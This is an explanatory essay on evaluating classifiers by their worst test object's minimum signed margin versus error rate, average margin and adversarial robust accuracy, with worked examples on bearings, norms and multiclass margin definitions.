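# Judging a classifier by its worst test object: the minimum signed margin compared with the average error rate

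## What the worst test object shows that the error rate does not

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter assigns emails to "spam" or "not spam", and a postal sorting machine assigns images of handwritten digits to the numerals 0 to 9. Developers usually train the rule by adjusting its parameters on examples whose correct classes they already know. They then judge it on labelled examples held back from training, called test objects. The error rate is the share of test objects that the classifier puts in the wrong class. In *Supervised Classification* (2017), Marco Loog describes this fraction as the de facto standard measure. Accuracy, which people quote more often, is one minus the error rate.

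Besides whether a classifier gets a test object right, we can record how far the object is from getting a different prediction. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The signed margin of a test object is its distance from this boundary, counted as positive if the classifier gets the object right and negative if it gets it wrong. A large positive margin means that the object would have to change a great deal before the prediction changed, while a large negative margin means that the object lies far inside the region the classifier assigns to a wrong class. The minimum signed margin is the smallest signed margin in the test set, and the worst object is the one with that margin.

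With a single measurement per object, all of this can be drawn on a line. Suppose a workshop sorts bearings into healthy and faulty by how strongly they vibrate, in millimetres per second, and its classifier predicts "faulty" for every reading above 5. The boundary is the point 5. In the drawing, H marks a healthy bearing and F a faulty one, and the bottom row gives the signed margins of four test objects.

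```
          H   F   |               H       F
--+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+--
  3       4       5       6       7       8

         +1  -0.5                -2      +3
```

The classifier is right about the healthy bearing at 4 and the faulty one at 8. It misclassifies the faulty bearing at 4.5, which is half a unit below the threshold of 5, and the healthy bearing at 7, which is 2 units above it. The error rate is therefore 50%, and the minimum signed margin is −2, set by the healthy bearing at 7, the worst object. If that bearing had vibrated at 5.6 instead, the error rate would still be 50%, but the minimum would be −0.6.

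With two measurements per object, the boundary is a line or curve in a plane, and with thousands, such as the pixels of an image, it is a surface that nobody can draw. The distance to the boundary then depends on how we choose to measure length, but its sign and size keep their meaning. Gaps between scores can't replace this distance, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes every gap ten times larger without changing the boundary or any prediction.

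### Why one object might decide the matter

The error rate is the mean of a penalty that is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, survey what averaging leaves out. When one class is much rarer than another, a classifier with the lowest achievable error rate can still do very poorly on the rare class. A decision that is best on average can also fail badly in a rare catastrophe. Holland and Tanabe regard the mean as one of many properties of the distribution of penalties, and apart from technical convenience and historical precedent they see no reason in principle to consider only the mean. The minimum signed margin fits their scheme if we take the negative of each signed margin as the penalty and report the largest penalty instead of the mean.

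Averages can hide failures in safety research too. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), on detecting unsafe and fabricated text, cites privacy research on attacks that try to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Such an attack can have high average accuracy and yet fail to identify a single record when it is allowed very few false alarms. Failures can also be concentrated on a few inputs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical test questions, the dangerous errors fell mostly on a small group of questions for which many models chose the same harmful answer. Supplying the models with clean evidence cut the mean rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Several questions still had high-risk error rates above 60% on average across all six ways of deploying the models.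 The worst questions in that study are the ones most often failed, with no measure of distance, but the reason for looking beyond the mean is the same.

A recent court case illustrates the harm a single error can lead to. On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert gun detector flagged a student's bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police with guns drawn then detained four teenagers, who are now suing, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The police response also depended on school staff. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, at 7:05 to 7:06 p.m., but the principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17. The students' lawyer told reporters that the county gets twelve false positives a day, according to WMAR-2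 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If so, an error rate gives this one the same weight as the other eleven.

The minimum signed margin might single out this image. Omnilert's spokesperson told CBS News that the picture closely resembled a gun, and a harmless object that looks very much like a gun plausibly lies far on the wrong side of the boundary. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert had 90 per cent confidence. That also suggests the image lies far on the wrong side, but the confidence is a score, and nobody has published a distance.

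An object's distance from the decision boundary doesn't measure how much harm its misclassification does. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun was "the worst possible outcome", but a detector can miss a real gun with a signed margin just below zero, and the crisps would then outrank the gun as the worst object. Someone who adopts the criterion because some failures are unacceptable is therefore also assuming that objects further on the wrong side are more serious failures. This is fairly plausible for the bearings, since a healthy bearing that reads 7 is further off than one that reads 5.6, but much less obvious for photographs.

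### Ten test objects, three classifiers

A small invented example shows how the criteria differ. Three classifiers, A, B and C, classify the same ten test objects. A gets nine right, each with a signed margin of 2.0, and one badly wrong, at −3.0. B gets eight right, each at 1.0, and two slightly wrong, each at −0.1. C gets all ten right, but only just, each at 0.05.

| Classifier | Signed margins of the ten test objects | Error rate | Minimum signed margin | Average signed margin |
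|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine of 2.0, one of −3.0 | 10% | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| B | eight of 1.0, two of −0.1 | 20% | −0.1 | 0.78 |
| C | ten of 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

C ranks first by both error rate and minimum signed margin. Leaving aside objects exactly on the boundary, the minimum is positive for a classifier without errors and negative for any other, so whenever exactly one candidate makes no errors, both criteria must rank it first. The criteria can disagree about classifiers that make errors. Here, A has a lower error rate than B (10% against 20%), but B has a higher minimum than A (−0.1 against −3.0). The average signed margin ranks A first and C, the only classifier without an error, last.

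Each criterion's ranking follows from the information it ignores. The error rate depends on the sign of each margin but not on its size. A's error rate would still be 10% if the margin of its misclassified object moved from −3.0 to −0.01 or to −300, and C's would be 0% whether its margins were 0.05 or 50. Yet a change of 0.06 in the wrong direction would turn any of C's correct predictions into an error, while A's nine correct predictions would all stay correct. The share of objects that stay correct under every change up to a given size is called the robust accuracy.

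The minimum signed margin depends on only one of the ten objects. Suppose that B had got all ten wrong, each with a margin of −0.1. Its error rate would be 100%, but its minimum signed margin would still be −0.1, well above A's. Few people would choose B over A, which is right nine times in ten. Because only one object counts, a single wrong label in the test set can also determine the result.

The average uses the sizes of all ten margins, but it lets good objects offset bad ones. A's nine comfortable margins more than offset the −3.0, and a classifier with ten margins of 1.5 would have the same average as A and no errors. If the signs are dropped, A's average rises from 1.5 to 2.1, because its worst mistake now adds 3.0 to the total instead of subtracting it. The order of the three classifiers happens to stay the same here (the unsigned average is 0.82 for B and 0.05 for C), but anyone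 reporting an average margin has to make clear which of the two they mean.

*Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) gives some idea of how much the error rate loses in practice by ignoring the sizes of the margins. The paper ran a linear classifier on the test posts of CrisisBench, a collection of messages about disasters, and split the predictions into five equal groups by the gap between the highest and second-highest score. Accuracy was 50% in the group with the smallest gaps, then 77%, 92% and 97%, and 99% in the group with the largest. The average is about 83%, which describes none of the groups well. These gaps have no sign, so they are not signed margins. The gaps for correct and incorrect predictions also overlapped, so a gap alone could not show whether a particular prediction was right. Still, the median gap was 1.26 for correct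 predictions and 0.32 for incorrect ones, so a typical error there looked more like B's than like A's. An error far on the wrong side is unusual, and the minimum signed margin is a criterion for finding one.

Another argument for the minimum concerns how test objects are sampled. An error rate is informative only if the test set contains each kind of object about as often as it will occur in use. In *Domain based classification*, written in 2005, Duin and Pekalska (2016) list cases where nobody can ensure this. The builder of a face detector cannot know where people will use it, and so cannot know how often each kind of non-face will appear. Engineers who test machine diagnostics have to induce some faults artificially. A mining company may have plenty of samples from one region and none from the next, where the mix of rocks could be entirely different.

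Suppose that the one test object A gets wrong, which B gets right, turns out to be more common than anyone thought, so the tester adds four more copies of it to the original ten objects. A now gets five of the fourteen wrong, an error rate of 36%, and B gets two wrong, or 14%. This reverses the order of A and B by error rate. It also reverses their order by average signed margin, since A's average falls to 0.21 and B's rises to 0.84. The minimum signed margins are still −3.0 for A and −0.1 for B. Duin and Pekalska accordingly treat copies of an object as redundant and say that one may delete them.

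The minimum signed margin does not depend on how often objects occur, but it has two other requirements. The test objects must cover the whole range of objects that can occur, so that every possible object is close to a test object, and distances between inputs must mean something for the application. If either requirement fails, the worst test object may be a poor guide to the worst object in use. Duin and Pekalska also concede that the approach makes it difficult to draw any conclusion about the probability of an error. It shows how serious the errors are instead.

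### From training objects to test objects

The idea of attending to the smallest margin came from training, long before it was used in testing. According to *Early History of Support Vector Machines* (Chervonenkis, 2013), the work began in Moscow in 1962 and the first publications followed in 1964. One of these, *On a Class of Perceptrons* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1964), describes a machine that learns to recognise a pattern from examples. The machine represents each object as a vector and scores it by its scalar product with a learned vector, the "generalized portrait" of the pattern. The portrait must give every example of the pattern a higher score than every example of anything else. Usually many vectors do so. Vapnik and Chervonenkis chose, among those of length one, the vector that makes the smallest score over the pattern's own examples as large as possible, and they proved that it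 is unique. They fixed the length because otherwise one could raise every score by stretching the vector.

The version that became standard comes from Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*. Their algorithm places the boundary between two classes so that the smallest distance from any training object to it is as large as possible. Only the closest objects, which they named supporting patterns, determine the result, and these are usually a small part of the training set. Classifiers of this kind are called maximum-margin classifiers, and the best-known family is the support vector machine. Boser and colleagues pointed out that the procedure minimises the maximum loss, whereas the usual methods of the time minimised an average such as the mean squared error. They also noted that this makes it very sensitive to atypical examples near the boundary,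 and that the largest possible margin does not guarantee the best performance on new objects.

Ordinary training can move a classifier towards the same solution without being designed to. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The minimum signed margin over the training objects kept rising towards the value that a support vector machine reaches. The average unsigned margin dropped sharply in the early rounds of training and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making errors on the training set. The minimum can therefore rise while the average falls on real data as well as in an invented example like A, B and C, although Wu and Yu add that one can construct data on which the two do not conflict.

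In all of this work on training, the algorithm chooses the boundary to suit the same objects over which it takes the minimum, so a high value is partly a product of the method. Duin and Pekalska instead take the minimum over a separate test set, and call one classifier better than another if its minimum signed margin there is larger. Suppose the workshop had trained its classifier on healthy bearings at 3 and 4 and faulty ones at 6 and 8. A maximum-margin algorithm would put the boundary at 5, halfway between 4 and 6, and the minimum signed margin over the training objects would be +1, the best that any boundary could achieve on them. On the four test bearings, the same boundary has a minimum of −2, because one of them is a healthy bearing at 7, which was not in the training set.

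## Defining the signed margin of one test object

The bearings had one measurement, one threshold and two classes, so there was only one way to calculate their signed margins. With several measurements or several classes, two people can correctly calculate different margins for the same object, and they may not even mean the same kind of quantity. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), writers use "margin" interchangeably for a difference between scores, a distance between inputs, and a distance between a network's intermediate representations.

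### Scores and distances

Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w·x + b for an input x, where w is a list of weights, one for each measurement, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds the results. The classifier predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative, which amounts to giving the second class a fixed score of 0. If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a test object x = (3, 4) from the first class has a score of 3·3 + 4·4 − 5 = 20. Its score margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, which is 20 − 0 = 20.

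The boundary is the line on which the score is 0. The score falls fastest when the object moves in the direction opposite to w. It then falls by 5 for each unit of movement, because the length of w is ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The object's score is 20, so it reaches the boundary after moving 4 units, at (0.6, 0.8). This distance is often called the geometric margin, and in general it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The signed margin is y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖, where y is +1 for an object of the first class and −1 for one of the second. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (Luo and Durrant, 2017) uses this definition for linear classifiers and takes the minimum over a training set.

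Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 200, but it also raises the length of w to 50, so the distance is still 4. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ removes this arbitrary scale, so we can compare the margins of different classifiers. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that score margins and distance margins are very different despite their similar names. They explain that people still use score margins because these can be computed exactly even for a deep network, where computing the exact distance is intractable. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use "margin" only for the distance and call the gap between scores the "logit margin" (a logit is a network's raw score).

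For a single linear classifier with two classes, the object with the lowest score margin is also the worst object, because every object's distance is its score divided by the same ‖w‖. This is not reliable with three or more classes, where the divisor differs for each pair of classes, or with a curved boundary.

### The norm and the units

The distance of 4 is Euclidean, the distance a ruler would measure. There are other norms, or rules for measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm counts only the largest change to any single measurement, and it is popular in work on images because it limits how much any one pixel may change. The sum norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

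Suppose each measurement can change by at most ε. The object's score can then fall by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the object can reach the boundary only if ε is at least 20/7, or about 2.86. Lowering both measurements by 20/7 moves the object to (1/7, 8/7), where the score is 0. The object's distance from the boundary in the maximum norm is therefore about 2.86.

The general argument works the same way. The usual family of norms has a parameter p. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ of a change δ is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the individual changes, taken without their signs. The sum norm is p = 1, the Euclidean norm is p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. If δ takes x to the boundary, then w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality, a standard result, states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It follows that

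```
‖δ‖ₚ  ≥  |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q
```

for every change that reaches the boundary. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, complete the proof by constructing a change for which the two sides are equal, so the right-hand side is exactly the distance. The norm with parameter q is called the dual of the norm with parameter p. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the maximum and sum norms are duals of each other, which is why the weights were added up to 7 above.

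| Norm used for the distance | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | largest weight, 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |
| Euclidean | length, 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Maximum | sum of weights, 7 | 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) |

The Euclidean and maximum-norm distances can differ far more when there are many measurements. With n measurements, the maximum-norm distance ranges from 1/√n of the Euclidean distance, when all the weights have the same size, to the full Euclidean distance, when the classifier uses only one measurement. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 measurements, so the maximum-norm distance can be as small as about 1/55 of the Euclidean distance.

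The choice of norm can therefore reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier ignores the second measurement and predicts the first class whenever the first measurement is positive. Our object at (3, 4) lies 3 from this classifier's boundary in every norm. The first classifier has the larger margin on this object in Euclidean distance, 4 against 3, but the second has the larger margin in the maximum norm, 3 against 2.86. Both comparisons are correct, so a margin is incomplete without a stated norm.

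Changing units has a similar effect. Suppose the second measurement is a length, and we record it in centimetres instead of millimetres. The object becomes (3, 0.4), and the first classifier needs the weights (3, 40) to keep making the same predictions. Its score is still 20, but the length of w is now about 40.1, so the Euclidean distance drops from 4 to about 0.5. The second classifier doesn't use this measurement, so its distance is still 3. It now looks much better than the first, although neither classifier's predictions have changed, because a unit step along the second measurement is now a centimetre instead of a millimetre. If we instead multiply all measurements by the same factor, for instance by putting pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance grows by that factor and comparisons between classifiers don't change.

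This matters in practice because many classifiers rescale their inputs first, and two classifiers may do it differently. The distances are comparable only if the tester measures both in the same original units or in one agreed rescaling. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation is common, but it is a judgement about which changes count as equally large, and a tester should be able to defend it for the application. *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space*, a paper on kernel classifiers, allows metrics other than the norms above and gives the example of inputs that are themselves the parameters of a probability distribution. A natural distance between such inputs depends on how different the distributions are, though it is harder to compute.

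### Inputs or features

A neural network turns the input into successive lists of numbers, called features, and usually ends with a linear step that turns the last list into scores. In the space of those last features, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the formula above gives the distance exactly. In the input space, the boundary is curved and the distance is hard to compute, though separate methods exist for this. A support vector machine with a kernel has the same difficulty because it separates the classes by a flat boundary in a feature space. Its margin is a distance in that space, and the object nearest to the boundary there need not be the nearest in the input space.

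The feature distance means very little on its own, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, point out that one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive constant and divide the weights of the next layer by the same constant. In networks built from the common ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones by zero, this leaves the scores unchanged but multiplies the distances at the layer in between by that constant. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the distances by the overall spread of the features. The result is a distance relative to the spread of the data in that layer, and it still doesn't measure how far an input would have to change.

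The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the features can change per unit of change in the input, so it converts a distance in feature space into a minimum distance in input space. If an object's features lie 2 units from the boundary, the input has to move at least 2/L before the prediction can change. This guaranteed distance is 2 units when L = 1 but only 0.04 when L = 50. Wu and Yu rely on this when they train networks for a larger average margin by pushing the features away from the boundary while keeping L close to 1.

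The guarantee works in only one direction, so a small feature distance can still correspond to a large input distance. L describes the steepest change anywhere, and the features may change much more slowly around most inputs. The nearest boundary point in feature space may also be one that no input produces. If L is unknown, a large feature distance can correspond to a tiny input distance.

The same reasoning connects score margins to distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a known Lipschitz constant, gives the guaranteed Euclidean distance for a correctly classified object as the score margin divided by L√2, where L now limits the change in the whole list of scores. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the true class's score falls while a rival's rises by the same amount. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier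 against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtained sharper guarantees for individual objects by using how fast the gap between two scores can change near each object. In our linear example that rate is 5 everywhere, so their bound is 20/5 = 4, the exact distance.

### The sign when there are several classes

With two classes, the sign of the margin raises few problems as long as it depends on the true class. Some authors define a signed distance whose sign depends only on the predicted class. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), for example, the distance is positive where the classifier predicts +1 and negative where it predicts −1. Multiplying this distance by the true label, +1 or −1, gives the signed margin.

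For any number of classes, Wu and Yu use the regions into which a classifier divides the inputs, one for each predicted class. The size of an object's margin is its distance to the edge of the region it is in, and the sign follows the same rule as before. They prove that this distance equals the size of the minimal perturbation, the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. Changing the prediction means leaving the region, so the size of the minimal perturbation is the shortest distance from the object to any point outside the region. A straight path to such a point crosses the edge, and the crossing is at least as close to the object as the point is, so the shortest distance is the distance to the edge. (Two classes tie exactly on the edge, and the rule for ties may still favour the old class, but an arbitrarily small further step changes the prediction.) The argument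 works for every norm and for curved boundaries.

Wu and Yu add that, for a misclassified object, the size of the negative margin is the smallest change needed to correct the prediction. This is true with two classes, because an object that leaves the wrong region can only enter the right one, but it can fail with three. Suppose a classifier that uses a single measurement predicts class 1 below 0, class 2 between 0 and 1, and class 3 above 1, and an object at −0.5, marked x, belongs to class 3.

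```
    class 1     |    class 2    |    class 3
        x       |               |
--------+-------+-------+-------+-------+---
      -0.5      0      0.5      1      1.5
```

The object leaves its region after moving 0.5, so its signed margin is −0.5. But that move only takes it from one wrong class to another, and the prediction becomes correct after a move of 1.5.

A popular formula, used by Jiang and colleagues, gives a third number. It takes the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, and divides this difference by the rate at which it changes. Suppose the three classes have the scores 0, x and 2x − 1, which produce exactly the regions in the drawing. At −0.5 the scores are 0, −0.5 and −2, so the formula compares class 3, the true class, with class 1 and gives −2/2 = −1. The absolute value is the distance to 0.5, where classes 1 and 3 tie, but class 2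 scores higher than both there, so the prediction is still wrong. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses the term "effective decision boundary" for the part of the tie between two classes where no third class scores higher, which excludes the point 0.5.

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, makes the same slip even though the explicit aim is to measure the distance to a correct prediction. The paper defines a signed distance between lists of output probabilities, with errors positive rather than negative. For an error, it is the shortest distance to an output that would be correct, but Boman computes it by making the true class tie with the highest other class. Suppose the true class has probability 0.1 and the other two have 0.5 and 0.4. The tie puts the true class and its highest rival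 at 0.3 each, so the class with 0.4 wins. The nearest output at which the true class is at least level with both rivals has all three at one third. That output is only slightly further away (0.294 against 0.283), but the formula doesn't compute the distance as defined.

With linear scores, an object leaves its region as soon as any rival overtakes the predicted class, so the distance it must move is the smallest of its distances to a tie between the predicted class and each rival. A misclassified object enters the correct region only when the true class beats all its rivals at once. It must therefore move at least the largest of its distances to a tie between the true class and each class now ahead of it, and it may have to move farther if objects have several measurements.

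These differences can change which object is the worst. If the example had a second error, an object at −0.9 that belongs to class 2, moving that object by 0.9 would take it out of its current region and make its prediction correct, so both rules give it a margin of −0.9. It is the worst object under Wu and Yu's rule, which gives the class 3 object only −0.5. Under the distance to a correct prediction, the class 3 object is the worst, at −1.5. Wu and Yu's rule can also give a lower margin to an object that is closer to the right class. A class 3 object at −0.1 gets a margin of −0.1, while one at 0.5 gets −0.5, although it is much nearer to the region where its prediction would be correct.

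Wu and Yu's margin suits measuring how stable a prediction is, right or wrong, and any method that finds minimal perturbations will compute it. For judging how serious an error is, which is how Duin and Pekalska use the minimum, I think the distance to a correct prediction is better when there are three or more classes. That distance is never smaller than the distance to the edge of the wrong region, so Wu and Yu's rule can understate how serious an error is but never overstate it. However, the distance to a correct prediction is harder to compute, and it is infinite if the classifier doesn't predict the true class anywhere.

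Some work searches for such corrections. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) studies "hypocritical examples", misclassified inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them right. These could hide the classifier's mistakes from a tester. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) looks for small changes that correct an error, but it also requires the changed input to be realistic, so the change it finds may be larger than the smallest one that corrects the error.

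Another convention gives every error a margin of 0. Ding and colleagues define the margin as the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong, so a prediction that is already wrong needs no change. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, define local robustness in the same way, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also sets the value for misclassified inputs to zero. This convention is reasonable for measuring how much disturbance a correct prediction can survive, but it does not work for the worst-case criterion, because every classifier with at least one error would get a minimum of 0, however large its worst error.

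### Signed and unsigned averages

Wu and Yu define the average margin differently in the two versions of their paper. The longer version, from July 2019, uses the mean of the absolute distances, and the shorter one, for a NeurIPS workshop later that year, uses the mean of the signed margins. The two means are equal when the classifier makes no errors, so the choice doesn't affect the results for handwritten zeros and ones once training has removed the errors.

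The choice between signed and absolute margins should matter a good deal for less accurate classifiers. Both versions include a small network that classifies only 54% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and give its average margin as 0.17. With 46% of the predictions wrong, the signed and absolute averages could agree only if the misclassified photographs lay almost exactly on the boundary. One of the two definitions therefore probably doesn't describe the printed figure, and the papers don't make clear which. Anyone who wants to compare another classifier's average margin with these numbers would have to recompute them.

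## How the minimum margin relates to robustness against adversarial examples

Much of the research on distances to the decision boundary concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. An object close to the boundary needs only a small change, so people who study adversarial examples measure the same distances that we need for signed margins. But they summarise the distances differently, and their summaries can rank classifiers in the opposite order from the minimum signed margin.

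### The smallest change to one object

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network misclassify an image. Their search starts with an image x and a chosen class l, and looks for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f assign the image to l:

```
minimise ‖r‖₂   such that   f(x + r) = l
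                and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1
```

The pixel limits ensure that the result is still an image. To get the minimal perturbation, we run the search for every class except the predicted one and keep the shortest r. Without the pixel limits, the length of this r is the size of the signed margin because, as Wu and Yu argue, the nearest point with another prediction lies at the edge of the predicted class's region.

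Limits on the measurements can make the distance to the boundary longer but never shorter. For the earlier classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the object at (3, 4) was 5 units from the boundary in the sum norm, and the nearest boundary point was (3, −1). If measurements can't be negative, the object can lower its second measurement only to 0 and must also lower the first by 4/3, so the distance becomes about 5.33. Anyone who compares published minimal perturbations with signed margins should check whether both respect the same limits.

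If the classifier gets x wrong and we choose the true class as l, the same search finds the distance to a correct prediction.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, derive the robust accuracy at a given size ε from minimal perturbations. For each test object they take the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, which is 0 if the classifier is wrong already. The robust accuracy at ε is the share of objects for which this size is greater than ε. Plotting it for every ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and can only fall. (In practice attack algorithms supply the sizes, and these can be too large but not too small.)

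Robust accuracy at ε is the share of signed margins above ε, and the error rate is the share at or below 0, if we count an object exactly on the boundary as an error. This works for any number of classes, since a correctly classified object that moves out of its class's region always gets a wrong prediction. The shares for the three invented classifiers A, B and C are as follows.

| Threshold t | A: share of margins above t | B | C |
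|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 (accuracy) | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The minimum signed margin is the threshold at which a column first drops below 100%. For C this happens at 0.05, so the drop appears on its robustness curve. A and B make errors, so their robustness curves start below 100%, and their minimums of −3.0 and −0.1 lie to the left of zero, where researchers don't usually draw the curve. With two classes, the share of objects with margins above −1, for example, is the accuracy the classifier would have if someone could move each misclassified object less than 1 unit toward its correct class.

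At ε = 0.5, the robust accuracy is 90% for A, 80% for B and 0% for C, even though C has the largest minimum margin. The minimum margin also ranks B above A, although A has the higher robust accuracy at every ε from 0 up to 2.

If a classifier makes no errors on the test set, its minimum margin is the size of the smallest attack that would succeed on any test object. Once it gets a single object wrong, the minimum is the depth of its deepest error and does not measure how easily someone could flip the correct predictions. If A's nine correct objects had margins of 0.001 instead of 2.0, its minimum would still be −3.0, but its robust accuracy at 0.5 would fall from 90% to 0%. Nearly every classifier for a realistic task makes some errors on a large test set, so in most comparisons the minimum does not measure adversarial robustness.

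A drawback of robust accuracy is that someone has to choose the threshold ε. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) draw two classifiers that both separate a small data set perfectly. At one threshold, half of the objects are vulnerable under the smooth boundary and none under the squiggly one. At twice that threshold, all of them are vulnerable under the squiggly boundary, but still only half under the smooth one. The squiggly boundary is better by minimum signed margin, since its nearest object is further away, but the smooth one is harder to attack at the larger threshold.

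The ranking of trained networks by robust error also changes with ε. Risse and colleagues compared four methods of robust training on the CIFAR-10 photographs, measuring ε in the maximum norm. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, had the lowest robust error of the four at ε = 1/255 (38%) but the highest at ε = 8/255 (92%). Training with a robust loss had robust errors of 43% and 73% at the same two values. Using the Euclidean norm, Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from a benchmark's reference value shifted 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by at least five places in the ranking.

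Two classifiers can have the same error rate, minimum margin and average margin and still differ in robust accuracy. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) consider objects at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), where those with a height of 1 or more belong to one class and the rest to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly, but Chowdhury and Urner point out that we may prefer a boundary that stays further from the lower object on the right. One such boundary stays at height 1 on the left and steps up to 1.45 on the right, halfway between the two objects there.

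| Object | Margin, horizontal boundary | Margin, stepped boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.325 |

At ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy is 25% for the horizontal boundary and 50% for the stepped one. At ε = 0.7, it is 25% and 0%. The minimum signed margin is 0.1 for both boundaries, and no classifier could raise it, because the two objects on the left are only 0.2 apart and belong to different classes. In general, the minimum signed margin can't exceed half the distance between the closest two test objects from different classes. One close pair can therefore give two classifiers the same minimum margin, however much they differ on the other objects. Chowdhury and Urner conclude that the radius a classifier has to withstand should vary from object to object, in proportion to the distance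 to the nearest object of another class.

### The average minimal perturbation

Averaging the distances is another way to avoid choosing ε. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) do this for two-class classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They write Δ_adv(x; f) for the Euclidean length of the smallest change to x that switches the prediction of f, and ρ_adv(f) for its average over all objects. In the terms used here, ρ_adv is the average unsigned margin. They contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine, which is a minimum.

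ρ_adv is unsigned, so it doesn't depend on the true labels. If we swapped the labels of all ten test objects, A's error rate would go from 10% to 90%, but its ρ_adv would still be 2.1. Its minimum signed margin would rise from −3.0 to −2.0, so the minimum wouldn't reveal the higher error rate either. As Fawzi and colleagues note, a classifier that assigns every input to the same class counts as perfectly robust, however poor its accuracy, because no change to an input can switch its prediction. The minimum signed margin does detect this failure, since it is minus infinity if the test set contains an object from another class.

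Fawzi and colleagues introduce ρ_adv because a classifier can have an error rate of zero even when the distances are very small. Each image in their example is a square of d pixels containing a single line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also slightly brighter, because a small number a is added to each of their pixels and subtracted from each pixel of the horizontal images. A classifier can therefore get every image right by using either the direction of the line or the total brightness.

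The linear classifier in the example scores an image by its brightness, as the sum of all pixels divided by √d, minus 1. In a vertical image, the line contributes √d pixels of brightness 1, and the added brightness contributes a for each of the d pixels, so the sum is √d + d·a and the score is √d·a. For a horizontal image, the score is −√d·a. The classifier therefore makes no errors. Each weight is 1/√d, so the weight vector has length 1 and the absolute value of the score is the distance to the boundary, which is only √d·a for every image.

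With four pixels and a = 0.05, this distance is 0.1. A second classifier uses the direction of the line. If we number the pixels down the left column and then down the right one, its score is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, which equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). This is 1 for every vertical image and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the value of a. The score is 0 when x₁ = x₄ or x₂ = x₃. The smallest change that achieves this moves two diagonally opposite pixels, which differ by 1, towards each other by 0.5 each, so the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

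```
vertical image     nearest point on the     nearest point on the
                   linear boundary          quadratic boundary

 1.05   0.05        1.00   0.00              0.55   0.05
 1.05   0.05        1.00   0.00              1.05   0.55
```

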